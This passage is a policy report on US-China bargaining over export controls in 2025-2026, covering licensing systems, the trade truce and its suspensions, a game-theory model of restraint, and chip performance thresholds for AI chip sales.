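# Negotiated Norms for Technology Exchange between the United States and China

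## What is traded, who controls it, and what counts as an agreement

The United States and China each restrict the technology that the other can buy, and since 2025 they have bargained over those restrictions. This report covers the norms that result from such bargaining. A norm is a shared expectation about how states behave, whether or not it is written down or legally binding. The restrictions are mostly export controls, which forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. They apply mainly to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

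The United States long refused to bargain with its export controls, on the ground that a national security measure is not a commercial concession. According to Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*, that position changed in June 2025, when China pledged more regular exports of critical minerals and the United States agreed to withdraw controls it had imposed only days before. A truce reached that autumn suspends some tariffs and export controls on both sides and, after an extension, runs to 10 January 2027.

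### What moves in each direction

The American side of the exchange is mostly computing technology. Developers train and run AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. The best-known are designed by the US company Nvidia. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Engineers lay out the circuits for both with electronic design automation software, and factories make them with machines that deposit, etch and print patterns on silicon. Companies outside the United States control parts of this supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced processors, South Korean firms make much of the memory, and some of the hardest machines to replace come from the Netherlands and Japan. According to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress,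 Washington therefore negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments to align their controls on chipmaking tools with its own.

China's strength lies further up the supply chain. Rare earths are a group of seventeen metals, and the magnets made from them go into cars and weapons. Gallium and germanium go into specialised chips and optics. In batteries, knowing how to make cells cheaply in huge numbers is often more valuable than the cells themselves. China controls the export of manufacturing know-how through a separate list, which JD Supra's *China Overhauls Its Export Control* identifies as the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Import and Export.

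All this is part of a much larger and shrinking trade. In 2025 the United States sold China goods worth $106.3 billion and bought $308.4 billion, both down by more than a quarter in a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026). The part that needs permission has usually been tiny. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022), also from the Service, put 18.1% of US exports to China in 2020 in categories on the American control list, and 97.9% of that trade, by value, left without a licence. Dollar values are a poor measure of leverage, though, because a car plant that runs out of magnets has to stop, however little they cost.

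Both countries control transfers of knowledge as well as goods. Under US rules, releasing controlled know-how to a Chinese national can require a licence; in 2020 the government denied three of 482 such applications. China's law also covers technical data, and it applies when a Chinese citizen provides a controlled item to a foreigner. Much knowledge still passes freely, and the Congressional Research Service lists joint research, open-source technology and training for Chinese staff among the channels that remained open in 2025. Both countries have moved towards tighter rules on personal data, and the US limits on TikTok's data transfers are a familiar example.

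### How an export control works

An American exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of dual-use items kept by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Each entry has a code and a technical description; advanced AI chips, for instance, fall under 3A090. The exporter finds the code that matches the product and looks up whether items under that code need a licence for the destination. The exporter then checks the end user and the end use, meaning who will finally have the item and what they will use it for. A product that is not on the list may still need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List, the BIS register of foreign organisations whose activities it considers contrary to US security or foreign policy.

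If the answer is yes at any point, the exporter applies for a licence to BIS, which reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The review policy matters as much as the list, because applicants nearly always lose under a "presumption of denial", whereas case-by-case review gives officials wide discretion. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, was already on the Entity List when BIS approved 113 licences for sales to it, worth $61.4 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021. A government can therefore loosen or tighten trade substantially without changing the published rules, and a negotiator who reads only those rules will misjudge what the other side is giving.

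Cadence, a US maker of chip design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021. The Congressional Research Service puts its penalties at about $213 million. Liability often depends on what the exporter knew about the buyer, which gives firms some protection when goods pass through several intermediaries.

None of this would apply to a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to Shanghai. The United States uses the foreign direct product rule for such cases, which Fox Business' *What is 'FDPR' and why is the US using it* traces to 1959. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out several versions, all built on two tests. A foreign-made item meets the first if it was produced directly with specified American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was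 produced with such technology. The second depends on the item's destination, recipient or use. In the version for advanced computing, the item must also meet the technical description of a controlled chip or computer, and the seller must have "knowledge" that it is bound for China or Macau, directly or inside something else.

The US foreign direct product rule can cover a chip made in Taiwan with an American etching machine, even if the chip contains no American parts. Since leading chip factories everywhere depend on some American equipment, the rule gives the US government a say over most of the world's advanced chips. It can therefore offer or withhold goods that American companies do not make. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the rule to Huawei's suppliers in 2020 and to China's advanced computing in 2022, and added versions for chipmaking tools in December 2024.

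### China's counterpart system

China's export controls were long scattered across separate regulations. The National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), in force since 1 December 2020, gave them a common legal basis. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) added detailed procedures for dual-use items and put the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) in charge of administering them.

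Much of China's export control law resembles the American system. It has a control list, a blacklist of foreign buyers, and a catch-all for unlisted goods that may endanger national security. The exporter must submit documents identifying the end user and end use, and the end user must promise not to change the use or pass the item on without permission. Fines for exporting without a licence are five to ten times the illegal turnover in larger cases, and fines for dealing with a blacklisted buyer are ten to twenty times.

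Licence terms matter for bargaining. A single-item licence covers one export to one end user and lasts at most a year, while a general licence covers repeated shipments for up to three years. MOFCOM has 45 working days to decide, but this period pauses while it consults experts or verifies the end user, and cases referred to the State Council, China's cabinet, have no deadline. A Chinese promise to "resume licensing" magnets could therefore mean three years of steady supply or a series of one-off permits that officials can delay at will. MOFCOM can also impose temporary controls on goods outside the list for two years at a time, with two extensions.

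Article 49 of the regulation is China's counterpart to the foreign direct product rule. It allows MOFCOM to apply Chinese controls to dual-use goods made abroad that contain specified Chinese items or were made with specified Chinese technology. It goes further than the American rule just described in that Chinese content alone can subject a good to the controls, though the United States has separate rules on American content.

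American and Chinese export controls differ more in their purposes than in how they work. China's law protects "national security and interest", and the added word "interest" is broad enough to cover an economic dispute. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese licensing now requires more disclosure about end use, which probably shows Beijing where American supply chains are weakest.

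### The controls of October 2022

From the 1990s the United States largely let China buy technology somewhat behind the best. James Lewis, a former US negotiator, recalls in CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* that Commerce officials in the early 2000s spoke of keeping China "two generations behind" in computer chips. Until 2020 BIS waived licences for many sensitive goods if the Chinese buyer was civilian. The first Trump administration tightened the rules company by company, with Huawei as the main target. In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser dropped the goal of only staying a few generations ahead. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, named computing as one of the three most important families of technology and called for "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later, on 7 October, BIS issued controls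 on China as a whole.

Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor* (2022) divides the rule into four parts: new list entries, wider foreign direct product rules, controls by end use and end user, and limits on what "US persons" may do. Under the last of these, an American engineer could need a licence to help a Chinese chip factory. K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022) explains that most licence applications faced a presumption of denial.

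The United States officially justified its controls on military grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes the targets as high-end chips "used in military applications". The argument for covering a whole country rests on military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, which BIS cited in the rule's preamble, as quoted in Akin Gump's *BIS Imposes New Controls to Limit the Development and Production*. If the army can get chips from a civilian laboratory, screening buyers one at a time achieves little. This premise complicates any later deal, because it implies that a Chinese promise of civilian use would also achieve little.

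Beijing holds that controls of this kind are an abuse. Article 48 of its 2020 law, which predates the October rule by two years, authorises countermeasures against any country that endangers China's security or interests "by abusing export control measures". The complaint has some basis, because a lead "as large as possible" is a goal about relative strength and, unlike a list of weapons components, has no natural stopping point. Just Security reports that American allies, too, came to question whether the motive was security or commerce. But China's wish for self-sufficiency, which critics such as Lewis blame partly on the chip controls, predates them. In 2014 China adopted a national plan to lead in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030.

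### The forms an agreement can take

A document's title does not reliably show whether it is legally binding. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a memorandum can be a treaty if the two governments intend it to be binding. American lawyers use "treaty" more narrowly, for agreements that go through the Senate. The table follows US practice, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) and *International Law and Agreements*.

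| Form | What it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty, with two-thirds of the Senate in favour | Both states in international law; can rank with a federal statute at home | Under its exit clause; modern presidents have usually withdrawn without Congress |
| Executive agreement, under a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own powers | Both states in international law; if it rests on presidential powers alone, it generally yields to a conflicting statute | Under its terms; usually the president can act alone unless the underlying statute or treaty limits this |
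| Memorandum of understanding | Depends on the wording and intent | As an agreement if binding; otherwise at will |
| Joint statement | Normally a political commitment, which is not binding in international law | At will, at a political cost |
| Matching unilateral steps | Neither state towards the other; each government's rules bind the companies they cover | Each side restores its own rule, or a suspension lapses |

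Under 7% of US international agreements since the Second World War have been Senate treaties. Binding agreements at least provide for orderly withdrawal. Most contain an exit clause (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*). Where there is none, the default rules allow a party to withdraw only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and they require twelve months' notice.

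Political commitments are attractive because a president can make one quickly, without a vote, and it can set expectations or serve as a draft for a firmer agreement. Since September 2023, a 2022 amendment has required the State Department to send Congress the text of significant non-binding instruments. However, the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) notes that the statute does not explicitly require oral instruments to be written down.

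Matching steps need even less formal agreement. Each government suspends one of its own rules because the other has done the same, and the truce works largely this way. A treaty usually stays in force if nobody acts, but when a dated suspension expires, the restrictions return automatically. Both sides keep their leverage, but companies that need five years to build a factory get assurances that last only months.

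### What an agreement has to settle

In a simple swap of Nvidia chips for a reliable supply of Chinese magnets, the two governments must first specify what is exchanged, because Washington can offer a licence for one sale, a softer review policy or the repeal of a rule, and these are worth very different amounts. They must also agree on where to set the limit for chips, since a chip just under today's threshold may matter little or a great deal depending on how many the buyer can link together.

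Someone also has to check how the buyer uses the goods. American officials cannot do this on their own, because Article 38 of China's 2024 regulation forbids Chinese companies to accept a foreign government's export-control inspection without MOFCOM's consent. No court can rule on a breach of a political commitment, so the two sides have to agree, in the text or at least in a common understanding, on what counts as a breach and how far the injured side may go in response. In May 2025, days after a first tariff deal, the Commerce Department warned companies worldwide against using Huawei's AI chips, and Beijing took this as a violation of what the two sides had just agreed.

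Negotiators may be unable to deliver what they promise. A president can promise licences that Congress later forbids, MOFCOM can promise approvals that need the State Council's consent, and the companies that own the technology may decide not to sell.

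## Trading suspensions: the truce over chips and minerals

The truce halted almost a year of retaliation that had begun over chips. In December 2024 the Biden administration widened its controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and MOFCOM replied with two bans in Announcement No. 46. The first stops dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), the second stops exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond, and orders closer checks on graphite buyers. China has since used the minerals ban in bargaining, but never the military ban.

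In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China added seven rare earths to its control list. Exporters then needed a licence to ship them to any country, so shortages threatened factories in Europe as well as the United States (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*).

### From Geneva to South Korea

Negotiators met in Geneva in May 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the talks lists American concessions only on tariffs. The United States would drop the increases of 8 and 9 April and suspend its 34% "reciprocal" tariff for 90 days, keeping a 10% tariff in the meantime. The Commerce Department then issued a warning about Huawei's AI chips. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that China responded by stopping rare-earth exports entirely. Each government accused the other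 of breaking the agreement.

The United States retaliated with its own export controls. BIS restricted chip design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics, through "is informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement on the recipient without changing the published rules. CSIS sees no clear security purpose in the ethane control and regards all of these controls as bargaining chips. Washington also suspended existing licences for aviation equipment and machine tools. John Larkin, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, also counts the revocation of Chinese students' visas among the US measures (in *Escalate or Stabilize?*).

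In London that June, the two sides undid most of this. The United States withdrew the software controls after a few weeks, restored the suspended licences and began processing licences for Nvidia's H20 chip. According to a memo from the House Republican Policy Committee, it also lifted the limits on energy exports and student visas. China promised to license rare earths. CSIS believes that Washington also committed itself, "at least implicitly", to issue no new export controls on China. The White House's later lists of terms contain no such promise, and much of the quarrelling since has been about whether Washington made it.

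The calm lasted until September. The United States put 23 more Chinese companies on the Entity List, and China opened trade investigations into American chips. On 30 September BIS published the affiliates rule, which extends the controls on a listed company to any firm in which it owns at least a half share. An exporter who used to check a buyer's name against a list would now also have to find out who owned the buyer. On 9 October China announced an expansion of its own controls that closely copied the American approach. It included an ownership test and claimed the authority to license goods that other countries make with Chinese rare earths. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea three weeks later and agreed to suspend both sets of rules.

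### What each side suspended

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the deal reached in South Korea covers subjects other than technology, including fentanyl chemicals, port measures and soybeans. The table includes only tariffs and export controls, with dates as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule (September 2025) | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
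| US "reciprocal" tariffs above 10% (April 2025) | Suspended; the Supreme Court has since struck down a core part of the tariffs | 10 January 2027 |
| US chip controls (2022 and later) | In force | Never suspended |
| China's wider rare-earth rules (October 2025) | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials (December 2024) | Suspended | 27 January 2027 |
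| China's licensing of seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force, with a promise of general licences | Never suspended |
| China's ban on exports to US military users (December 2024) | In force | Never suspended |

Each government mostly gave up measures it had created during the dispute. The affiliates rule was six weeks old when its suspension began, and China's October rules were a month old. The United States did not change the chip controls that had led China to impose the minerals ban.

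The White House described the result more generously, saying China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals by issuing general licences to American users and their suppliers. But a general licence leaves the licensing requirement in place, and MOFCOM decides who gets one. In Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund likewise says of the later extension that China has paused restrictions aimed specifically at the United States but kept the system behind them.

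Suspensions are also easy to renew. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its own with a short final rule, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which legally required no advance notice or public comment.

### Three summits and a thinner set of promises

By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the American wording on minerals had softened. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) no longer states that China will eliminate controls, only that it "will address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about its restrictions on selling rare-earth processing equipment and know-how. MOFCOM's summary of the summit did not mention rare earths. In Aaj TV's *White House gets small rare earth win* (2026), Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China called this gap "not ideal, but fine", because both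 governments had credibly signalled that they wanted stability. He is probably right about that, but it is less reassuring for a company waiting for yttrium, because it is hard to hold China to a promise that only the United States has published.

China's promises on farm goods and aircraft were more specific. It promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year through 2028, on top of an earlier pledge to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year, and approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft.

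In August, while the truce was in force, China retaliated against US Federal Communications Commission restrictions on Chinese routers, drones, testing laboratories and submarine cables, and against new American import curbs on robotics and power inverters. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reports that MOFCOM tightened licensing for drones and drone parts bound for the United States and barred six American entities from dealings in China, and that the government opened a security review of imported printers. MOFCOM called the package "overall restrained". Neither the Chinese nor the American measures changed any of the suspensions in the table.

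Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a two-month extension. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met his Chinese counterpart to explore "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), but he did not commit to finishing one by the new deadline. The White House now spoke of getting rare earth shipments back to "appropriate levels", an unquantified phrase quoted in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). After the third summit, in Shenzhen in November, the Chinese account did not mention the truce, rare earths or chips.

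### The two boards

The Beijing summit created two standing bodies. The Board of Investment is a forum for officials to discuss obstacles to investment, and neither government has announced that it can make decisions. The Board of Trade is meant to manage trade in "non-sensitive" goods. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg pointed out that when the White House announced the board, nobody had explained which goods those were or what managing trade in them meant.

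Under product lists published in September, the two governments are to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, or about 28% of what the United States sold to China in 2025 and just under 10% of what it bought. China's list is mainly farm products such as corn, wheat, dairy and meat, with some medical equipment and raw materials, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). The choice of products looks designed to help China meet its $17 billion farm pledge.

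There is a practical reason to leave sensitive goods out. Cutting the tariff on an advanced chip would not get it to a Chinese buyer without a licence, and officials who judge security risks decide on licences. Both governments also insist that their export controls protect national security, which makes it awkward to hand them to a body that negotiates trade in goods such as corn. Keeping the two apart means that a dispute over chips need not hold up the farm trade. But the board has no authority over the goods most likely to wreck the truce, and disputes about those still go to the two presidents.

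Trivium China (2026) nevertheless thought the boards might be the most important result of the Beijing summit, because a low-key mechanism could settle problems without making each one a "summit-level event". It is too early to tell. The Board of Trade held its first official meeting on 13 November, six months after its creation (Renshaw and Singh, 2026, *Trump says Board of Trade has brought 'greater balance' to US-China ties*). Within the week, Trump credited it with results, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still described the tariff deal as unfinished.

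### What arrived, and what did not

By late November China was on track to meet its soybean pledge for 2026. It had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it promised, and rare-earth shipments remained far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines ordered 50 of the 200 Boeing aircraft that month, the largest order from a Chinese airline since 2017.

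The rare-earth shortfall affects industries unevenly. In May, carmakers and consumer electronics firms were receiving licences, while companies in fields with possible military uses still faced delays. Shortages of yttrium, used in heat-resistant coatings for aircraft engines, and scandium, used in chip manufacturing, had hurt American producers. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the delays are deliberate pressure or the result of a licensing office taking military end use seriously.

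Chinese indium exports to the United States fell by 77% in the 14 months from February 2025, compared with the same period a year earlier, and Aaj TV links this to the controls. The fall shows how much a licensing rule can cut trade, but it does not show that China broke its word. More than half of that period came before the South Korean deal, and indium was not among the minerals for which the White House had announced general licences.

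American compliance is easier to judge because the United States mostly promised not to act. It has kept the affiliates rule suspended. It was also slow to keep its more active promises. Larkin found in 2025 that companies were waiting for H20 licences from Washington while others waited for rare-earth licences from Beijing.

Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat now at a Beijing think tank, explains the slow deliveries more bluntly. He told Reuters that the Chinese "won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once" but will do it step by step. Holding something back leaves Beijing leverage if Washington turns tougher.

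### The November test

Washington took a tougher line on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, when the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that MOFCOM protested the next day that such practices "deviate from the important consensus" of the two leaders, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it was contrary to the two sides' "common understandings", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

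China could easily have retaliated by letting its suspension of the minerals ban lapse on 27 November and cutting off gallium. Instead, MOFCOM announced on 24 November that the suspension would continue until 27 January 2027. That is 17 days after the rest of the truce expires, apparently because each extension adds two months to the old date.

China says the chip rule violated the leaders' understandings, yet it has kept the truce. One possible reason is that the White House's published terms do not forbid new controls on chips. They commit the United States to suspend the affiliates rule, which it did. China's complaint therefore rests on the unwritten promise that CSIS traces to London, and Beijing can protest about that promise while keeping the written exchange intact. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University makes a similar point in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip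 retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), saying that China is keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and "retains a re-escalation switch".

Timing may also have mattered. Xi wants calm relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, and he expected to see Trump again within weeks. Jensen Huang, who favours selling advanced chips to China, had also just returned as Nvidia's chief executive after Trump lobbied for him. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspects that China had planned the extension before Huang's return but announced it early as a signal to Trump, though no direct evidence supports this.

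In May 2025 a warning about Huawei chips led China to stop all rare-earth shipments, but eighteen months later a broader American measure led to two statements and an extension of the truce. The next strain comes from new tariffs over excess manufacturing capacity, which Washington announced plans for on 25 November. The rate for China would be 20%, although people familiar with the plan had told Bloomberg that total rates would stay within agreed levels. Analysts expected any further extension of the truce to wait for the mid-December meeting of the Group of 20 leaders in Florida.

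### Why restraint can hold

A simple game theory model helps explain why a government might leave a control suspended when restoring it would bring an immediate gain. In each round, each government chooses restraint or restriction. If both choose restraint, each gets a payoff R. If only one restricts, it gets a larger payoff, T, because it gains leverage and still receives the other's goods, while the government that chose restraint gets the lowest payoff of all. If both restrict, each gets P, which is smaller than R. If they play only once, both restrict, because restriction gives a higher payoff whatever the other government does.

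Repetition can change the outcome. Suppose each government will answer any restriction by restricting in every later round. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with the present one. It is low if the government is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Permanent restraint is then worth R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). Restricting first is worth T now and P ever after, or T + wP/(1 − w). Restraint is at least as good when

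w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is the one-time gain from restricting first, and the denominator is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later round.

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A government with w = 0.6 gets 7.5 from restraint and 6.5 from restricting first, so it holds back. Suppose both countries then build substitutes, such as new mines in America and domestic design software in China. Mutual restriction now hurts less, so P rises to 2 and the threshold to 2/3, or about 0.67. The same government still gets 7.5 from restraint but now gets 8 from restricting first, so the truce fails even though neither government has become less patient.

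These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured the real ones. The result also assumes that T stays fixed, which is doubtful, because a rival with substitutes suffers less from being cut off and so concedes less to restore access. If T falls to 4 as P rises to 2, the threshold returns to 0.5. Substitutes therefore endanger the truce mainly when they protect a country from retaliation more than they reduce what it can gain by cutting off its rival. This could easily happen for one country and not the other. For example, a Chinese alternative to American design software would help protect China from retaliation without reducing its 99% share of the world's primary gallium production.

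The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that each side sees clearly what the other has done, but a licence that takes eight months may be a restriction or a backlog. It treats each government as one player, but Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, partly attributed Beijing's patience in November to American agencies having "different practices". It omits companies and third countries. It also assumes that punishment is permanent and total, but in 2025 both sides resumed talks within weeks, so restricting first lost a government less than the formula implies. Cooperation would also break down if both sides knew which round was the last, because neither would have anything left to lose by restricting in that round. The truce has survived its expiry dates so far because both governments expected to renew it.

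Shen's remark about delivering step by step fits the model quite well. Small instalments limit what either side can gain by reneging, which lowers T. They also reduce the amount of trade, so R falls too.

### Coercion or a start

CSIS's researchers think this kind of bargaining makes matters worse, because if a government can win something by removing a control it imposed for leverage, both governments learn to keep controls in reserve. Rare-earth licensing did help push Washington to back down in 2025. A lasting drawback of the design software controls was that Beijing moved funding to Chinese software firms, with an urgency that did not fade when the United States lifted the controls a few weeks later. CSIS adds that such trades make it harder to recruit allies for joint controls.

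The argument about learning is persuasive for 2025, when each round of controls reached further than the one before. It explains the whole escalation less convincingly, because controls were multiplying before anybody bargained with them. By CSIS's count, the United States added about ten Chinese companies a year to the Entity List between 2014 and 2018, and 264 in 2024, though many of those had helped Russia evade controls. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023. CSIS also reports that American export control actions affecting China effectively stopped after the South Korean deal. Its researchers count this as a loss, because BIS could no longer use controls for their proper purpose, but it is also evidence that bargaining can restrain both sides, at least for a while.

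Larkin was more hopeful before the South Korean summit because the talks had already survived several setbacks, and they have survived more since. For over a year, neither government has brought back a control it suspended, despite the August retaliation and the November chip rule. The truce works better at stopping escalation than its critics expected, but it has achieved little as a way to exchange technology. Rare earths flow less freely than before the trade war, and American chip controls are tighter than when the two presidents shook hands. Two-month renewals also give companies good reason to keep looking for substitutes.

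CSIS proposes that the two governments discuss the controls themselves, including how each adds items to its lists, how companies get on and off them, how officials verify end users, and how far each country's rules reach abroad. The November dispute was about the last of these. Neither board can discuss that issue under its present terms, since one handles non-sensitive goods and the other handles investment.

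## Setting limits for chip sales

The truce never covered American chip controls, but Washington loosened them for China twice in 2025. In July it agreed to license the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, and in December it offered the far stronger H200. An agreement on such sales has to specify which chips China may buy, how many, at what price and for whose use. It also has to specify how the limit changes as technology improves, because a limit that matters today may be pointless in three years. The American offers included no such provision.

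### Measuring a chip

Regulators need a measure of computing power that a company can work out before it applies for a licence. The United States uses total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made its main test for AI chips:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. AI models' computation consists mostly of these steps. Data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the data sheet. The chip's score is this speed multiplied by the bit length, which is the size of the numbers in bits. Many chips process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so they get the same score at both sizes. If a chip's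 scores differ between sizes, the highest one counts.

The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16). The H200 performs about 989 trillion, for a TPP of 15,824. The TPP definition excludes speed gained by skipping zeros, so TPP can't be calculated from Nvidia's advertised figure of 1,979 trillion for the H200, which assumes that half of the numbers are zeros the chip can skip.

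The table uses the manufacturers' specifications, rounded. All the chips are Nvidia's except the MI325X, which comes from its American rival AMD.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4.8 |
| MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6.0 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8.0 |

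Under the 2023 rule, the strictest controls on data-centre chips start at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. A lower tier covers weaker chips if their performance density, or performance per square millimetre, is high enough. It starts at a TPP of 2,400 for moderately dense chips and at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more. The H20 falls outside this tier because its TPP is 2,368 and its density is about 2.9.

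Nvidia has designed chips for China to fit within US export limits. The 2022 controls restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing power and the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which kept their full computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test a year later, and Nvidia then designed the H20. The revised controls were more effective, since the H20 has only 15% of the H200's total processing performance (TPP).

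TPP does not measure how fast a chip can read data from memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. An H20 can read those 70 gigabytes at most 57 times a second, so it can generate at most 57 tokens a second for a single user. The limit for an H200 is 69. For this task, the H20 therefore reaches 83% of the H200's speed with 15% of its computing power, and it is faster than the H100. Operators who serve many users at once benefit less from the H20's memory, because the chip can use each parameter it reads for all of them, so computing power becomes the bottleneck.

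Training depends heavily on computing power, which is why Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, calls the H20 ill-suited to training large models but ideal for inference (running models already trained) in *Back to the Future*. A limit on total processing performance (TPP) alone restricts training more than inference. The American rule of January 2026 therefore makes chips eligible for a lenient review only if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is just under both limits, while the B200 exceeds both.

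### A ceiling that stays put or one that moves

The Biden administration followed what Rhodium Group calls a "freeze-in-place" strategy. It capped the performance of the chips China could buy, then tightened the cap, and expected the American lead to grow as chips improved. The older American practice was to keep China a set distance behind by raising the limit as the best American chips improved.

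The table compares a ceiling fixed at 21,000 TPP with one that lets China buy whatever was the best American chip two years earlier, if the best chip starts at the B200's 36,000 TPP and doubles in TPP every two years. That growth is slower than Nvidia's pace from 2020 to 2024.

| Year | Best US chip (TPP) | US lead over the fixed ceiling | Ceiling with a two-year lag (TPP) | US lead over the lagged ceiling |
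|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36,000 | 1.7 times | 18,000 | 2 times |
| 2 | 72,000 | 3.4 times | 36,000 | 2 times |
| 4 | 144,000 | 6.9 times | 72,000 | 2 times |
| 6 | 288,000 | 13.7 times | 144,000 | 2 times |

If the best chip improves by a factor g each year and the lag is L years, the lead under a lagged ceiling is g^L. This lead stays constant while progress is steady and widens if progress speeds up, even if the rule doesn't change. The fixed ceiling is more generous than the lagged one at first, but becomes much stricter within two years.

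A fixed limit is also more likely to become irrelevant. Once a Chinese company can make a 21,000-TPP chip cheaply and in quantity, a ban on selling anything better still denies China the best chips, but sales below the limit no longer give American firms much of a hold on the market. In defending H20 sales, the Trump administration argued roughly that a fixed limit would hand the Chinese market to Huawei as soon as Huawei could match it. Rhodium Group calls the alternative a "sliding scale", in which the limit rises with what Chinese chipmakers can produce.

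Rhodium Group points out that if better Chinese chips lead Washington to relax its controls, Beijing has one more reason to subsidise them. The benchmark is also hard to measure. For 2025, American government sources put Huawei's output of its Ascend AI chips at 200,000, while other estimates reached 700,000 or more, partly because Huawei had used front companies to get components from TSMC. A limit tied to the best American chip avoids both problems, since Nvidia publishes its specifications and Beijing cannot influence them. But a Chinese leader would find it politically hard to sign a text that keeps China two years behind, so such a limit is easier to imagine as an American policy that Beijing tolerates than as a clause in an agreement.

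The number of chips sold matters as much as their quality, because a buyer can link many weaker chips together, though this takes more power and engineering. Limits on quantity can also be measured in TPP. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that gave most countries, though not China, a quota. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the quota at 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which a country could double through an agreement with Washington. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, BIS declined to set allocations for later years because security needs and the industry were changing. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, but BIS's reluctance to set future quotas even for friendly countries suggests that it would be hard to write a quota for China that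 changes over time.

### The H20, banned and restored

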